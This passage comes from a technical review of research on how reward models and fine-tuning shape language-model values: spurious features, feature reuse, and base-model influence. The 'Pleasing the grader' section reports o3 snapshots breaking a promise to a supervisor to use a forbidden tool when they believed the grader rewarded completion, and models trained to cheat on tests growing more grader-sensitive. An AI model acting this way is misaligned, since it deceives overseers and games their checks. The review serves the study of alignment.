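| "Film" rather than "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| A high rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| An even number of spaces | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 0.5 |

The hardest intended feature seemed to need about 12,300 distinguishing prompts, compared with about 250 for the word "film". The hyphen and the spaces appear in both the top and bottom rows with their roles reversed, and they gave opposite results depending on which one the reward followed.

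The exact shares are less reliable than the general trend. The measured ratios for "film" and for the rating have overlapping margins of error. The figure of 0.5 has a bigger problem. When half the prompts are rival-only, negative text is the correct response to three quarters of all prompts, because it is also correct for prompts with neither feature. GPT-2's reward fell sharply on prompts with both features, and Cruz and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to write negative text every time. A model that did this would do very well on rival-only prompts without having learned anything about spaces.

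The researchers also tested GPT-2 on intended-only prompts, which it had never seen in training. In the rating task, training on more rival-only prompts also improved performance on these, but in most of the other tasks it did not reliably do so. GPT-2 may have learned what to do for each kind of training prompt separately, without learning that only the intended feature mattered.

In the tomato example from the start, a developer could add many comparisons in which a flattering falsehood loses, and the reward model could learn to penalize flattering falsehoods without learning to reward accurate answers that the user doesn't want to hear. It would be safer to include both agreeable answers that are false and accurate answers that contradict the user.

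Results were similar overall with a larger GPT-2 and on a second task, which involved toxic language. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which training had not converged on a good policy, and each test included only one competing feature. They warn that larger models on realistic tasks, with many competing features, may behave in more complicated ways. There is no particular reason to expect size alone to remove the preference for easy features. Adding layers strengthened that preference in small networks that Hermann and colleagues trained from scratch.

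### False cues that a model brings with it

Developers often try to remove false cues from their fine-tuning data. This keeps the model from learning those cues from the data, but it doesn't necessarily erase cues the model already learned in pretraining.

Suppose confident passages in the pretraining text were more often accurate than hesitant ones. A model might then begin preference training with a score of a × (accurate) + b × (confident), where a and b are both 1. To keep tone from influencing the result, the developer rewrites every answer in the preference data to be equally confident. The b term then cancels out of every comparison in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the gradient with respect to b is zero and b stays at 1 however many comparisons the developer collects. When the model later scores answers that differ in tone, it still adds a point for confidence.

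Varying tone independently of accuracy works better. The accurate answer's lead is a − b = 0 when it is hesitant and 2 when it is confident. Comparisons with smaller leads change the weights more, so a comparison with a hesitant winner initially lowers b about four times as much as one with a confident winner raises it. With equal numbers of each, b moves towards zero.

Even this assumes that the model represents accuracy and confidence separately. A reward model with a new output layer wouldn't inherit the value of b, but it would inherit any overlap between the two features. Laubrock's experiment on authorship is a real case of an inherited cue, since the news articles were labelled correctly but gave no way to tell that the base model's direction had the opposite meaning in chat.

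### Pleasing the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied reward-seeking, a rival to the intended concept that training on distinguishing examples may not remove. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a set of automatic tests in reinforcement learning. A reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows the developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

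The usual remedy would be to add tasks on which the two concepts lead to different behaviour. For example, developers could include tasks that a model can finish only by lying, and have the grader reward honesty. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will be honest and earn full reward. Training can penalise it only when it misjudges the grader. If the grader mistakenly rewards the lie, training favours the reward-seeking model. This differs from the case of the hyphens and spaces, where the reward itself distinguished the features.

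Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader instead. They trained one copy of a model on synthetic articles and memos in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, even though using it would help them complete a coding task.

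The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. An early snapshot broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern.

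Similar tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. When the documents set users, OpenAI's leadership and European law against each other, the models' preferences changed much less. This difference counts against the simpler explanation that later snapshots had just become better at absorbing documents. However, the rise was clear in only two of the four main evaluations and mixed in the other two.

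Learning to cheat on tests also made models more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

It is unclear how general the effect is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the test on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, which could explain the difference, but the choice of tasks or some feature of the base model could also explain it.

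### Starting frequency and usefulness

Extractability alone wouldn't predict that reward-seeking increases during training, since the base model's features are the same for the whole run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) offers a simple formula that brings in the reward as well. It covers GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. In each batch, a behaviour's log-weight, which determines how likely the model is to show it, changes by

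gain = learning constant × share of attempts that show the behaviour × its average advantage

The advantage is how far an attempt's reward lies above the average for its group, after normalisation. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts needs 30 times the advantage of one that appears in 30% to gain as much. The Beam researchers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage, predicted its development better than that frequency alone. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy has a similar structure, with one factor for the model's earlier behaviour and another for the reward.

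Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning determine how common a behaviour is at the start of RL, while the tasks and the grader determine its advantage. If the intended strategy and a rival always earn equal reward, only their starting frequencies favour one over the other. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how an early lead can then grow through what it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

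A trait can also spread without helping the model earn reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a policy that is just a table of probabilities for a fixed set of actions. The reward depended on each action's quality, and the researchers gave the actions a separate trait that was correlated with quality. Traits that were positively correlated with reward became more common, and those that were negatively correlated became rarer. A table has no internal features to extract, so in this case the correlation was enough to change how common a trait was.

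Variety in the training tasks could favour reward-seeking. If training uses 100 equally common environments, each with its own trick for scoring well, then each trick helps in 1% of training, while working out what the grader rewards helps in all of it. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a mathematical toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate by the end of training even if it starts out very rare.

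The argument explains why reward-seeking might outcompete narrow tricks, but not why it would outcompete the intended concept. Doing what the developers want is just as general a strategy, and it also works in all 100 environments if the graders are accurate. The graders' mistakes give reward-seeking its advantage, so better graders might help more than a narrower range of tasks, which could bring back the tricks. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring such training pressures so that researchers can test arguments like this one.

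Højmark and colleagues did not measure how extractable the concept of a grader was in o3, so their results can't separate the contribution of usefulness to the change from that of the starting features. They expect any capable model to represent its users, developers and graders clearly, because all three matter to its situation. If so, a more capable model's better features would make both the developers' intentions and the grader's preferences easier to learn.

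## Does fine-tuning build new features or reuse existing ones?

Fine-tuning mostly reuses features learned in pretraining. It changes when and how strongly a model uses them, and it can do this with very little data. But long reinforcement learning can also combine existing skills into procedures that the base model almost never produced. Researchers disagree about which of these better describes training after pretraining. The answer matters for value learning because training that only re-weights existing features is limited to concepts the base model already represents, while training that builds new features could add a missing concept.

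### One mechanism behind several biases

The most direct evidence for reuse comes from a study of a form of sycophancy. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a cue that hinted at a wrong option without giving real evidence for it. They used four types of cue: a remark such as "I think the answer is B", a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and an example in the prompt that gives the same question a wrong label. They measured how often a model that was right without the cue switched to the cued option. Aligned models switched between 4% and 98% of the time, depending on the model and the cue.

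To find the parts responsible, the researchers ran each model on the question with the cue but replaced the output of a few attention heads with their output from a run without the cue. If the correct answer returned, those heads had carried the cue's effect. In versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 7 to 9 billion parameters, replacing the output of eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the errors across the four cue types, compared with at most 8% for eight random heads. When the researchers selected heads without using one type of cue, those heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors from that type. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the effect involved more heads.

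Most of the base models abandoned right answers to follow cues when they received the questions as plain text, although a common explanation for such errors is that human raters reward agreement. In this format, later training significantly reduced cue-following in four of the six model families. In chat format, alignment training seemed to be the cause of cue-following because four of the six base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, so they had few right answers to abandon.

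Gupta and colleagues also copied the base model's weights for these heads into the aligned model, and the aligned model's cue-following barely changed. They copied only some of each head's weights, so they claim only that later training "does not build the circuit we identify". Later training may still change these heads in other ways.

### What later training changed

The researchers fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues. In chat format, the fine-tuned model followed cues at least as often as a model trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads they had found in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama accounted for 54% to 73% of these errors. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of code had about the same effect on behaviour, though the eight heads accounted for less of it. Without any training, eight turns of generic dialogue in the prompt raised the share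 of cued answers from 22% to 69% on questions where an aligned model followed the cue. None of this material rewarded agreement, so a developer could not have prevented the effect by removing flattery from the fine-tuning data.

Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of cues. The researchers compared models before and after this stage in two public training pipelines, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, where the stage rewarded checkable answers rather than human approval. In 12 of 13 tests, a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer more after reinforcement learning than before. A 70-billion-parameter model showed no change, but reinforcement learning had altered its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter model.

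Gupta and colleagues also swapped the two models' attention patterns on the same prompt in six middle layers just below the circuit. For suggested answers, this moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other model's level. In Tulu-3, some random sets of layers did about as well, apparently because they included one of the circuit's main heads. Sets that avoided the circuit had little effect. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have changed how strongly the earlier layers feed the cue into an existing mechanism.

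The effect differed in strength between two models fine-tuned from the same Llama base, so the base model alone did not determine it. Cues raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's instruction-tuned model than in Tulu-3.

The mechanism also helps the model use correct suggestions, which makes it harder to remove. In a small Gemma model, reducing attention to a suggested answer to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the errors added by wrong suggestions, but also 76% of the accuracy added by correct ones. Pretraining had left a general tendency to follow hints, and later training reused it without making it more selective. The attention heads involved played only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers, so they don't explain flattery in general.

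### How many bits does fine-tuning add?

The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, is a broader version of the case for reuse. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Supporters point out that a thousand examples, training a few weights, or a good prompt can be enough to adapt a model. Critics, including Lambert, object that performance often keeps improving with far more training.

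Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turned the dispute into a question about program length:

complexity of a task = length of the shortest program that reaches a given score

complexity given a model = the same length when the program can use the model's weights for free

They interpret the hypothesis to mean that many tasks are complex by the first measure but simple by the second. They couldn't compute the length of the shortest program, since no one can, so they built short programs and used their lengths as upper limits on it. These programs contained compressed prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights.

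A program of 4,358 bits, about as much as a short paragraph of text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without such a program, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could reach only 1.1% with random weights, but 67.6% after pretraining, with a program of about 5 million bits. After the later training stages, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits hardly helped, because the model already performed well. So pretraining made good performance possible and later training reduced the number of bits needed to reach it, although part of this reduction may come from mathematics problems of the same kind in the later training data.

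Short programs are weaker evidence for reuse than they appear, because program length measures information, not computation. A few lines of code could generate puzzles, check the answers and train a model on them for months. The program would be short even if the training built new abilities.

### Combining skills into new procedures

Debates about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities usually rely on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise, but the base model should catch up given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this pattern on standard reasoning tasks in 2025. But in the same year, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to combine two functions it had only learned separately.

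Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, showed how both results can be right. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was correct, which excludes lucky guesses. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20, which the base model almost never solved. Problems far beyond the model's ability gave it too little to learn from.

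A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data consisted of simple two-operation problems in an unfamiliar story setting. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on harder problems in that setting. The skill did not transfer when the simple problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but at 1% it transferred even to problems with 20 operations. The pretraining objective was the same throughout, and a small amount of early exposure determined whether later training could extend the skill to the new setting.

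*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a task whose rules the researchers wrote, so they could follow the new procedures in detail. Their model learned to rewrite strings one step at a time, for example by replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". In reinforcement learning, it had to reduce a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time.

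The base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", which combines the two rules above and did not appear as a step in pretraining. At first the model mainly got better at single steps. Shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations, so a shorter run could have suggested that reinforcement learning only amplifies existing abilities.

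Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked less well. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol, so some successful attempts contained invalid rewrites, and this method imitated them along with the rest. Reinforcement learning with GRPO also uses the failures. For any pattern in the attempts at one problem,

change in the pattern ∝ share of successes that contain it − share of failures that contain it

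Suppose 8 of 16 attempts succeed, and each step is scored by the share of successes that contain it minus the share of failures that do. A valid shortcut that appears in 6 successes and 1 failure scores 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625, so it becomes more common. An invalid rewrite that appears in 4 successes and 6 failures scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so it becomes rarer. Imitating the successes would instead copy the invalid rewrite, because half of them contain it.

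The shortcuts also depended on the order of individual steps in the pretraining text. They emerged reliably when steps that shortened a string often followed one another. When Abdulsalam and colleagues broke up these sequences but kept the overall frequency of the steps the same, the model hardly developed shortcuts.

They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model that they first taught to simplify logical circuits one step at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one step at a time, with 16 attempts at each. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, it also correctly applied a shortcut that training had neither demonstrated nor required.

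These studies are therefore strong evidence that fine-tuning can add new procedures. But they examined what the models wrote, not their internal states, so they don't show whether a new procedure involved a new feature or only a new way of using old ones.

### Having the parts without finding the solution

A model may have every skill a task needs and still learn nothing from reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, demonstrated this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, going back to 0 after 9. Applying F then G to 41728 gives 17284 and then 47284. Each problem required two to four operations, including both F and G, and the model received a reward only if every step was right.

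Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows their accuracy in a single attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
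| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

In the second row, all three models carried out F and G almost perfectly when tested on each separately, but none solved a test problem in 64 attempts. If every attempt fails, all attempts earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Only Gemma had any successes to reinforce. It happened to solve 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once, which was enough for it to reach 48%.

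Qu therefore distinguishes whether a base model has the necessary skills from whether it ever produces a complete solution within a practical number of attempts. If both are true, reinforcement learning amplifies what the model can already do. If the model has the skills but never produces a solution, it needs examples of how to combine them, or easier problems first. If it lacks the skills, it needs other training to acquire them.

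It can be hard to tell whether fine-tuning built a new feature or reused an existing one. Models that had learned F alone and then saw 300 combined examples scored about 0% when Qu tested G in isolation. Yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%. A test may therefore miss a skill that the model uses only in other contexts.

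### Comparing a model's features before and after training

Researchers have also looked for new features inside trained models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, ideally one direction for each feature. A crosscoder does this for two models at once, with the same strengths but separate directions:

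base model's state ≈ Σ strength of feature j × its direction in the base model

tuned model's state ≈ Σ strength of feature j × its direction in the tuned model

If a feature's direction has about the same length in the base and fine-tuned models, they share the feature. If its length in the base model is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained copies of two Qwen base models on the same mathematics data, using supervised fine-tuning for one copy of each and reinforcement learning for the other. Most features were shared. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to add and remove many features, and reinforcement learning far fewer.

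They also identified 50 features in one model and 16 in the other that seemed to explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics improved other tasks. Amplifying these features in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the tested answers, which suggests that the models already had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. However, the base model had got all the test questions wrong, so changing an answer could not lower the score. With four options per question, switching at random to a different answer would correct a third of them. Several of the results are close to that, so the relevant comparison is with amplifying random features.

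### How the comparison can mislead

Some crosscoders make old features look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this to a common penalty on the length of the directions, which keeps the descriptions simple. Suppose a feature contributes 0.3 to the base model's state and 1 to the tuned model's, its strength is fixed at 1, and the penalty is 0.6 times the length d. For each model, the crosscoder minimises

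(true contribution − d)² + 0.6 × d

The best length is the true contribution minus 0.3, or zero if that is negative. This gives 0 for the base model and 0.7 for the tuned one, so a feature that only became stronger looks new. In a second kind of error, the crosscoder describes the same concept with one dictionary entry for the tuned model and different entries for the base model.

Minder and colleagues tested for both errors by measuring how well a supposedly new direction fits the base model's states. When they compared Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, these errors affected most of the 3,176 apparently new features. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, without penalising length, largely avoided the errors. It still found features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information and several kinds of refusal. Chat training may therefore create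 some features that matter for values, although the comparison covered only one layer and the base model could represent the same concepts elsewhere.

Shi and colleagues used a length penalty of the kind that Minder and colleagues criticise, so supervised fine-tuning may have added fewer features than they counted. Their comparison with reinforcement learning is more reliable because the penalty was the same for both. But if one training method changes the strengths of existing features more than the other, it would also cause more of them to be miscounted as new.

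A crosscoder can also miss real changes. It has to describe the whole state with few features, so it tends to ignore changes that are small or rare. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models and trains it to predict those differences. This method found features that controlled the new behaviour in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, compared with six for an earlier design with reserved features and four or five for standard versions. It found no new features when comparing two identical models.

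They also added the new directions to the states of the models from before this narrow training. Most of these models had already been instruction-tuned. With a direction added, a model that had correctly rejected a false claim about baking cakes at 450°F endorsed it. Kassem and colleagues found the same with directions for broader misconduct, and interpret these as abilities that were present but inactive. The earlier model can therefore respond to the direction, but it may never produce that direction itself. In another case, fine-tuning had given a model a preference for cats. Adding the direction made the earlier model talk more about animals in general, so the specific preference was probably not already present.

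Even the amount of change depends on how researchers measure it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model that was already instruction-tuned. On one task, the internal states in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.96 before and after training, but their descriptions by a fixed sparse autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.56. Both figures can be right because a cosine of 0.96 allows a change perpendicular to the original state of up to 29% of its length, which can switch many weak features on or off. The fixed autoencoder also has no entry for a new feature, so it either represents the feature as a mixture of old ones or leaves it out. This result comes from one small model, but the measurement problem affects any claim that fine-tuning "barely changed" the features.

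Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies them to Llama and Qwen models, which share neither weights nor design. The same approach might eventually help compare a model trained on next-token prediction with one trained on masked-token prediction.

### From reasoning skills to values

In the reasoning experiments, base models failed because they could not assemble a solution. In value learning, by contrast, a base model can usually write both honest and flattering replies already, so in Qu's terms both have support and reinforcement learning can amplify either. Pass@k can measure whether the model is able to produce the honest reply, but not which concept will control its choice between the two after training.

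GRPO compares successes with failures, and it removed invalid rewrites because these were more common in failures. But if accuracy and agreement always occur together in the data, the comparison strengthens both equally and can't settle the choice between them.

The reasoning studies suggest that when a good judgement requires a model to combine concepts it already has, such as what a person believes and what would harm them, later training might be able to teach the combination even if the base model rarely produces it. This would need a reward that reliably identifies good judgements, and value learning has no equivalent of checking every step of a calculation. Reasoning may also help less when there is nothing to calculate. When Tulu-3 reasoned before answering, the share of correct answers it abandoned because of a cue fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic questions, but only from 92% to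 64% on knowledge questions. Many moral questions are probably more like the knowledge questions, since a model can't calculate the answer from the question.

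## How much of a reward model's judgement comes from its base model?

Two reward models trained on the same human comparisons can still favour different values, partly because their developers started with different language models. The best evidence comes from Christian and colleagues, who compared Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models and measured how much preference data it takes to shrink the difference between them. Other biases, such as higher scores for long answers, seem to come mainly from the preference data. Nobody appears to have tested whether the pretraining objective contributes.

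### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model can score any answer, including ones no person would write. Christian and colleagues use it to score every token in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which gives a complete ranking of one-token answers without sampling. In earlier work on ten reward models, the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in how much the models' token rankings differed.

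The researchers connected the rankings to values using word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The main list covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships with others ("love", "friends"). It contains word stems, which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion had turned "win" into "winter".

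They then compared ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. To save computation, they scored only nouns from the list for the main comparison. They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

When asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The reversal is a useful check, because a model that gave "love" a high score whatever the question would have ranked it high both times. On a second list, of words about moral principles, the differences did not always reverse. The Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher for both questions, so that difference may have little to do with values.

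The differences in agency and communion were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random draw from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a lot. The top ten answers of the Gemma-based models included five communion words on average and no agency words. Those of the Llama-based models also favoured communion, but less exclusively, with an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

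### A reward calculated from two language models

The same pattern exists before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that small instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma gave to 82 nouns as answers for the best and worst thing. For the best thing, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The models showed the same pattern before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning alone can't have created it.

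The researchers also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. In reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the ideal tuned model is

P_tuned(answer) = P_start(answer) × e^(reward / penalty strength) / constant

Solving for the reward gives

reward = penalty strength × log [P_tuned(answer) / P_start(answer)] + another constant

DPO uses the same relationship. The formula also works for two models when neither was tuned from the other. If we treat Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the tuned one, it gives the reward that would train Gemma to give Llama's answers.

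The raw log ratio has a practical problem. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" 40% of the time and Gemma 10%, which gives a log ratio of 1.39. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a billion in Llama and one in a trillion in Gemma gets 6.9, although neither model would ever produce it. The researchers therefore weight the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½ × (P_Llama + P_Gemma) × log (P_Llama / P_Gemma)

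"Freedom" now scores 0.35 and the meaningless token scores almost zero. As a test of the measure, a copy of Gemma was trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the weighted score ranked all ten at the top.

"Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a real Llama model with a real Gemma model. The gap generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters for Llama and 27 billion for Gemma. Larger models' answers to this question were therefore not converging, though the models may still be converging in other ways.

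It isn't obvious why a high probability for "Freedom", which is a prediction about text, should carry over to a reward. Developers replace the word-output layer when they build a reward model (*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, 2026), so the preference must reach the reward model through the rest of the network. Christian and colleagues leave open which features are responsible.

### Training on identical comparisons

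The ten public reward models differ in their preference training as well as their base models. To keep preference training the same, Christian and colleagues used identical data and settings to train their own reward models from instruction-tuned versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion).

When the two models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from a collection called Skywork, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stabilised without closing. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

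The researchers also trained on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second collection. Reducing the difference between Gemma's and Llama's reward models seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons or more, though only one of the run sizes tested was above that level. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma's. The gap between Qwen's and Llama's reward models did not narrow during training on Skywork and remained after 106,000 comparisons from the second collection.

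One public pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had kept the original word-output layer and added a penalty to preserve the models' ability to generate text. These choices may also have preserved the inherited values, as we would expect if a penalty on change keeps a network close to its pretrained features. The researchers did not test this separately.

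These experiments show that the base model affects a reward model's judgement even when the training comparisons are the same. They are less informative about how much data would remove that influence in general, because the training curves come from one question, the models were small, and the training method adjusted only a limited set of added weights. Full fine-tuning might have changed the models more.

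### Why the gap stops closing

The gap may persist because ordinary comparisons contain little information about agency and communion. If both answers to a cooking question focus equally on individual goals, training on them leaves the inherited reward for agency unchanged. If so, a few hundred comparisons that set agency against communion could change the reward model more than another 100,000 ordinary ones, though Christian and colleagues did not try this.

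Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, provide some support from chat models. They asked models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. In standard preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. Training on UltraFeedback, one of these datasets, usually changed the models' stances only modestly, although one method raised support on climate change by 27 percentage points. Preference training did reshape the models' stances when the researchers used a dataset they had built with clearly different values in the chosen and rejected answers.

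Their results also limit what we can attribute to the base model. Supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same base model became more supportive of immigration when trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset. Fine-tuning on example replies can therefore change expressed values quickly, at least on political questions, where GPT-3.5 often declined to take a side.

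### Honesty and kindness

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (which appeared at a 2026 conference as *Inside you are many wolves*), Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found another lasting effect of the base model. In their test, someone tastes a friend's cake and privately rates it from one to five stars. The language model then picks what this person would say from four descriptions and their negations. For a one-star cake, "not amazing" is kinder than a blunt verdict and still conveys some information.

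The researchers fitted a formula from the psychology of politeness to each model's choices:

P(remark) ∝ e^(α × [w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression])

Information is how well the listener could infer the true rating, and kindness is how high a rating the listener would infer. Impression is how clearly the remark signals the balance between information and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w describe the trade-off, and α is how consistently the model chooses the remarks with the highest total.

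The study trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama on two feedback datasets, using two methods for each, DPO and PPO (a common form of reinforcement learning). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. In all four combinations of dataset and method, the Qwen model put more weight on information and less on impression than the Llama model did. Training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF did, but neither dataset made the two models converge.

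Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model may matter more than the feedback data or the training method. However, their design does not fully test the effect of the feedback data, because PPO used the same ready-made reward model in every run. Switching datasets changed the prompts and the earlier supervised stage but not the reward model. Under PPO, the balance of information and kindness that the speaker wants to project converged near 0.7 for both base models, perhaps because they shared that reward model. Under DPO, this balance approached 1, the most informative value, for Qwen but not for Llama.

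Training also began with a supervised stage on the preferred answers, which may have reduced the differences between the base models before the measurements started. The results agree with Christian and colleagues' main finding that preference training changes values early and leaves a gap between base models.

### Biases from the preference data

Some biases appear in reward models whichever base model they started from. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models, two built on Gemma and two on Llama, all trained on the Skywork collection. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, kept the rest as similar as possible, and compared the choices of people and reward models between the versions. The amount of the added feature had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and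 a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (0.36).

The training data contained some of the same tendencies. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites a similar imbalance in open datasets, where annotators chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, and notes that reward models amplify it.

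The Bradley–Terry loss explains part of this amplification. If people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the longer answer scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model with this gap correctly predicts the 60% rate, but it scores the longer answer higher every time. Reinforcement learning maximizes these scores, so raters' mild preference for length becomes a consistent incentive to write longer answers.

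The base model may still affect how strongly such a bias develops, because length and lists are probably easy features to extract. Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the four models, which hide any such differences. The evidence that data can change these biases is stronger. The researchers added training comparisons in which the rejected answer was rewritten to contain more of the unwanted feature. Disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the original models had not favoured more than people did, so the extra training overcorrected.

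In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give a rough idea of how the two influences compare for sycophancy. They took questions that a reward model could answer correctly, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and measured how often the reward model then favoured the wrong answer.

| Base model | Developer of the reward model | Agreement with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
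| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Skywork | 24% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Skywork | 31% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Skywork | 43% |
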